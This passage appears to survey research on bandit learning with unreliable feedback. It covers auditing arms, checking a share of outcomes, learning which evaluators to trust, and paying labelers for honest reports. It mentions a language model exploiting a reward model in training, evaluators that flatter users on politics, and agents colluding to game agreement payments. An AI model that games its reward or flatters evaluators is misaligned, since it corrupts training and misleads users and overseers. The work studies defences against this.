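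Checks can also help against an attacker with a limited corruption level C who moves before the learner draws an arm. Secure-BARBAR checks each arm m/K times, then runs BARBAR but keeps each new estimate close to the arm's checked average. This replaces the corruption term KC in the regret bound with K·min{C, T√(K/m)}, up to logarithms. With K = 2 arms, T = 1,000,000 rounds and m = 10,000 checks, T√(K/m) is about 14,000, so the checks improve the bound only if C is larger than that. The proof also includes a loss of up to m from the checked pulls, which the theorem leaves out.

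All these results assume that an arm's true mean never changes. But a restaurant that recognizes the mystery diner could cook better that evening, and Secure-ETC would not detect a decline in its chosen arm after the last check.

### Making use of unchecked reports

Discarding every unchecked report is safe but wastes information if most reports are accurate. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) instead uses an easily obtained, possibly biased signal to predict every outcome. The learner checks a random share p of outcomes and corrects the estimate for each one it checks by the prediction's error divided by p. If p is 5%, an error of 0.4 changes the estimate by 8. The estimates are right on average however misleading the signal is, but bad predictions make them noisier.

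In one of Wang's experiments, a language model learned arithmetic from a reward model that it could exploit. Training on the reward model's scores alone reduced its accuracy from 0.82 to 0.32. Checking 5% of the answers raised accuracy to 0.98, the same as checking them all.

A check must reveal the outcome that regret depends on. Wang considers two worlds with opposite outcomes but the same reports and the same answers to every audit of intermediate events, so a learner that never checks outcomes can't tell them apart. If the best policy earns 1 in both worlds, then in one of them this learner has at least an even chance of losing half of that reward.

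### Evaluators who lie only in some contexts

In *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* (Ghasemi and Crowley, 2026), the false reports come from evaluators rather than arms. The learner sees a context, chooses an arm and receives scores from several evaluators, who may be people or AI models. An evaluator might grade arithmetic honestly but tell users what they want to hear about politics.

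Suppose ten evaluators are unreliable only in certain critical contexts. In those contexts, arm 1 is worth 0.7 and arm 2 is worth 0.3 in world A, and the values are swapped in world B. The evaluators give the same scores in both worlds.

| Evaluators | Score for arm 1 | Score for arm 2 | Honest in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | world A |
| 3 and 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | world B |
| 5 to 10 | 1 | 1 | neither |

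In one of the two worlds, the learner loses at least 0.2 per critical round on average. The median score doesn't help, because it is the same in both worlds. The evaluators' records in other contexts don't help either, because every evaluator is honest there.

Ghasemi and Crowley's proof of linear regret uses a different construction, and it has a gap. The liars give the same scores in every world, and in one world those scores are true. All evaluators agree in that world, so the learner can tell the worlds apart. Letting two groups of equal size swap roles, as in the table, repairs the proof.

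Their remedy is to audit each round with probability p, which tells the learner whether the arm it chose was good. If p is 5% and a tenth of the rounds are critical, the learner gets a useful audit about once every 200 rounds. The algorithm, CESA-LinUCB, uses the audits to learn how far to trust each evaluator in each context. It weights all scores by this trust, audited or not, and chooses arms with LinUCB. The stated regret bound is of order

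√(T·d_VC/p) + d√T + ε_tol·T,

up to logarithmic factors. Each term has a different source:

- The first term comes from trusting the wrong evaluators. By round t, the learner has seen about pt audits, and its chance of misjudging an evaluator is of order √(d_VC/(pt)). Adding this up over T rounds gives the term. The VC dimension, d_VC, measures how complicated the boundary between an evaluator's honest and dishonest contexts can be. It is d + 1 for a linear boundary with d features.
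- The second term is LinUCB's usual cost of learning how d features affect the rewards.
- The third term arises because the learner treats an evaluator as trustworthy if its bias is at most ε_tol. Such a bias can cost up to ε_tol in every round, however many audits there are. With ε_tol = 0.01 and a million rounds, this adds up to 10,000.

With 20 features, 5,000 rounds, a linear boundary and audits in 5% of rounds, the first two terms are about 1,450 and 1,410, ignoring constants and logarithms.

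The proof is incomplete because it counts the reward lost in rounds when the learner trusts a lying evaluator, but not the later effect of the false scores, which remain in the regression. The bound also assumes that comparing an evaluator's score with an audit reveals the evaluator's reliability more often than not. This assumption becomes harder to satisfy as the learner improves, because an evaluator who praises everything will agree with most audits once the learner usually chooses good arms.

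The simulations were more encouraging. Two of ten evaluators were honest, three lied in half of all contexts and five praised everything. CESA-LinUCB's regret levelled off near 100, while LinUCB's grew linearly whether it used the average or the median score. Auditing fewer than 1% of rounds was not enough to learn whom to trust, and auditing more than about 5% brought little further improvement.

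Audits can also be uninformative in some contexts. *Gaussian Process Bandits for AI System Optimization with Selectively Verified Feedback* (Wu, 2026) studies a learner that has a fixed number of audits and doesn't know in which contexts they will reveal a difference between arms. If the informative contexts are one of four known groups, the learner must audit all four and needs about four times as many audits as if every context were informative. If they could be any quarter of a huge number of contexts that rarely recur, the learner can't find out which ones are informative, so it has to average over all of them. Averaging shrinks the observed gap between arms to a quarter of its size, so the learner needs about sixteen times as many audits.

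Guessing where to audit can increase regret. When Wu estimated the informative contexts from AI judges' verdicts, the two resulting policies had about 12 and 16 times the regret of a learner that audited uniformly.

### Fact-checking first, then paying for agreement

A learner can stop checking reports altogether if it learns from early checks how to pay agents so that they report honestly. In *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), N agents label the same items, such as images. Looking at an item costs an agent effort worth c, and the agent can guess without looking or lie about what it saw. The learner pays all the agents rather than choosing among them, and its regret is the total it pays above the cost of their effort.

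Suppose half of the images show cats and half show tigers, each honest agent is right 90% of the time, and the effort of labeling an image costs an agent c = 0.1. Two honest agents then agree 82% of the time. The learner pays an agent 5/32 if its label matches another agent's and charges it 5/32 otherwise. If the other agent is honest, an honest agent earns (0.82 − 0.18) × 5/32 = 0.1 on average, which equals the cost of its effort, and a guessing agent earns zero on average.

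Setting these payments requires knowing how accurate the agents are. If they are right only 80% of the time, honest work earns about 0.056, which doesn't cover the effort. Agents would then guess instead of looking, which would corrupt the data the learner needs to correct the payments.

Han and colleagues' mechanism, DRAM, therefore begins with a warm start, in which an outside expert provides the true labels and the learner pays agents for matching them. Agents then do best by reporting honestly, provided they recognize each label well enough. Once the learner's estimates are accurate enough, it dismisses the expert and pays agents for agreeing with one another, with a safety margin to allow for estimation errors. The errors shrink like 1/√t, so the margin can shrink at the same rate, and the extra payments to N agents total order N√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability,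 each agent does best in every round by reporting honestly if the others do. No mechanism that keeps agents honest in this way can improve on the rate N√T.

In theory, the warm start needs only order log log T rounds, because the learner revises its payments only about log T times and the sample needed grows with the logarithm of that number. But the constants are large, and in a simulation with three agents, three labels and a million rounds, the warm start took about 100,000 rounds. At 3 per label, the expert cost about 300,000, while the agents' effort cost 900,000 over the whole game. Han and colleagues found no profitable lie in any of 1,000 runs.

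The guarantee assumes that agents care only about their current payment. An agent that plans ahead might lie now to raise its later payments. Agents can also collude after the warm start. If everyone in the cat-and-tiger example always reports "cat", they all agree and each earns 5/32 without looking at the images. The learner can't detect this by measuring disagreement alone, because there is none, but in this example it could notice that reports of tigers had suddenly stopped.

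### What is checked and who must be trusted

| | Rangi and colleagues | Ghasemi and Crowley | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the learner checks | the true reward of a pulled arm | whether the chosen arm was good | the true label of an item |
| How often | order Σ log T / Δ_i² rounds | a random share p of all rounds | order log log T rounds at the start |
| Whom it must trust | the checker | the checker, and some evaluators in each context | the checker, and agents' short-term self-interest |
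| Regret, without logarithms in the last two | Σ log T / Δ_i in true reward | √(T·d_VC/p) + d√T + ε_tol·T in true reward | N√T in excess payments |

Only Ghasemi and Crowley's audits are sure to continue throughout the game, so they are the most useful if evaluators might change their behaviour later. However, the regret bound assumes that evaluators don't change their behaviour.

The checker need not be perfect. If it swaps 0 and 1 in a random 10% of its reports, every gap shrinks by a fifth, and the learner needs about 1.6 times as many checks. A checker that an arm can bribe is far worse, because its errors would favour that arm and the learner could again be unable to tell the two worlds apart.
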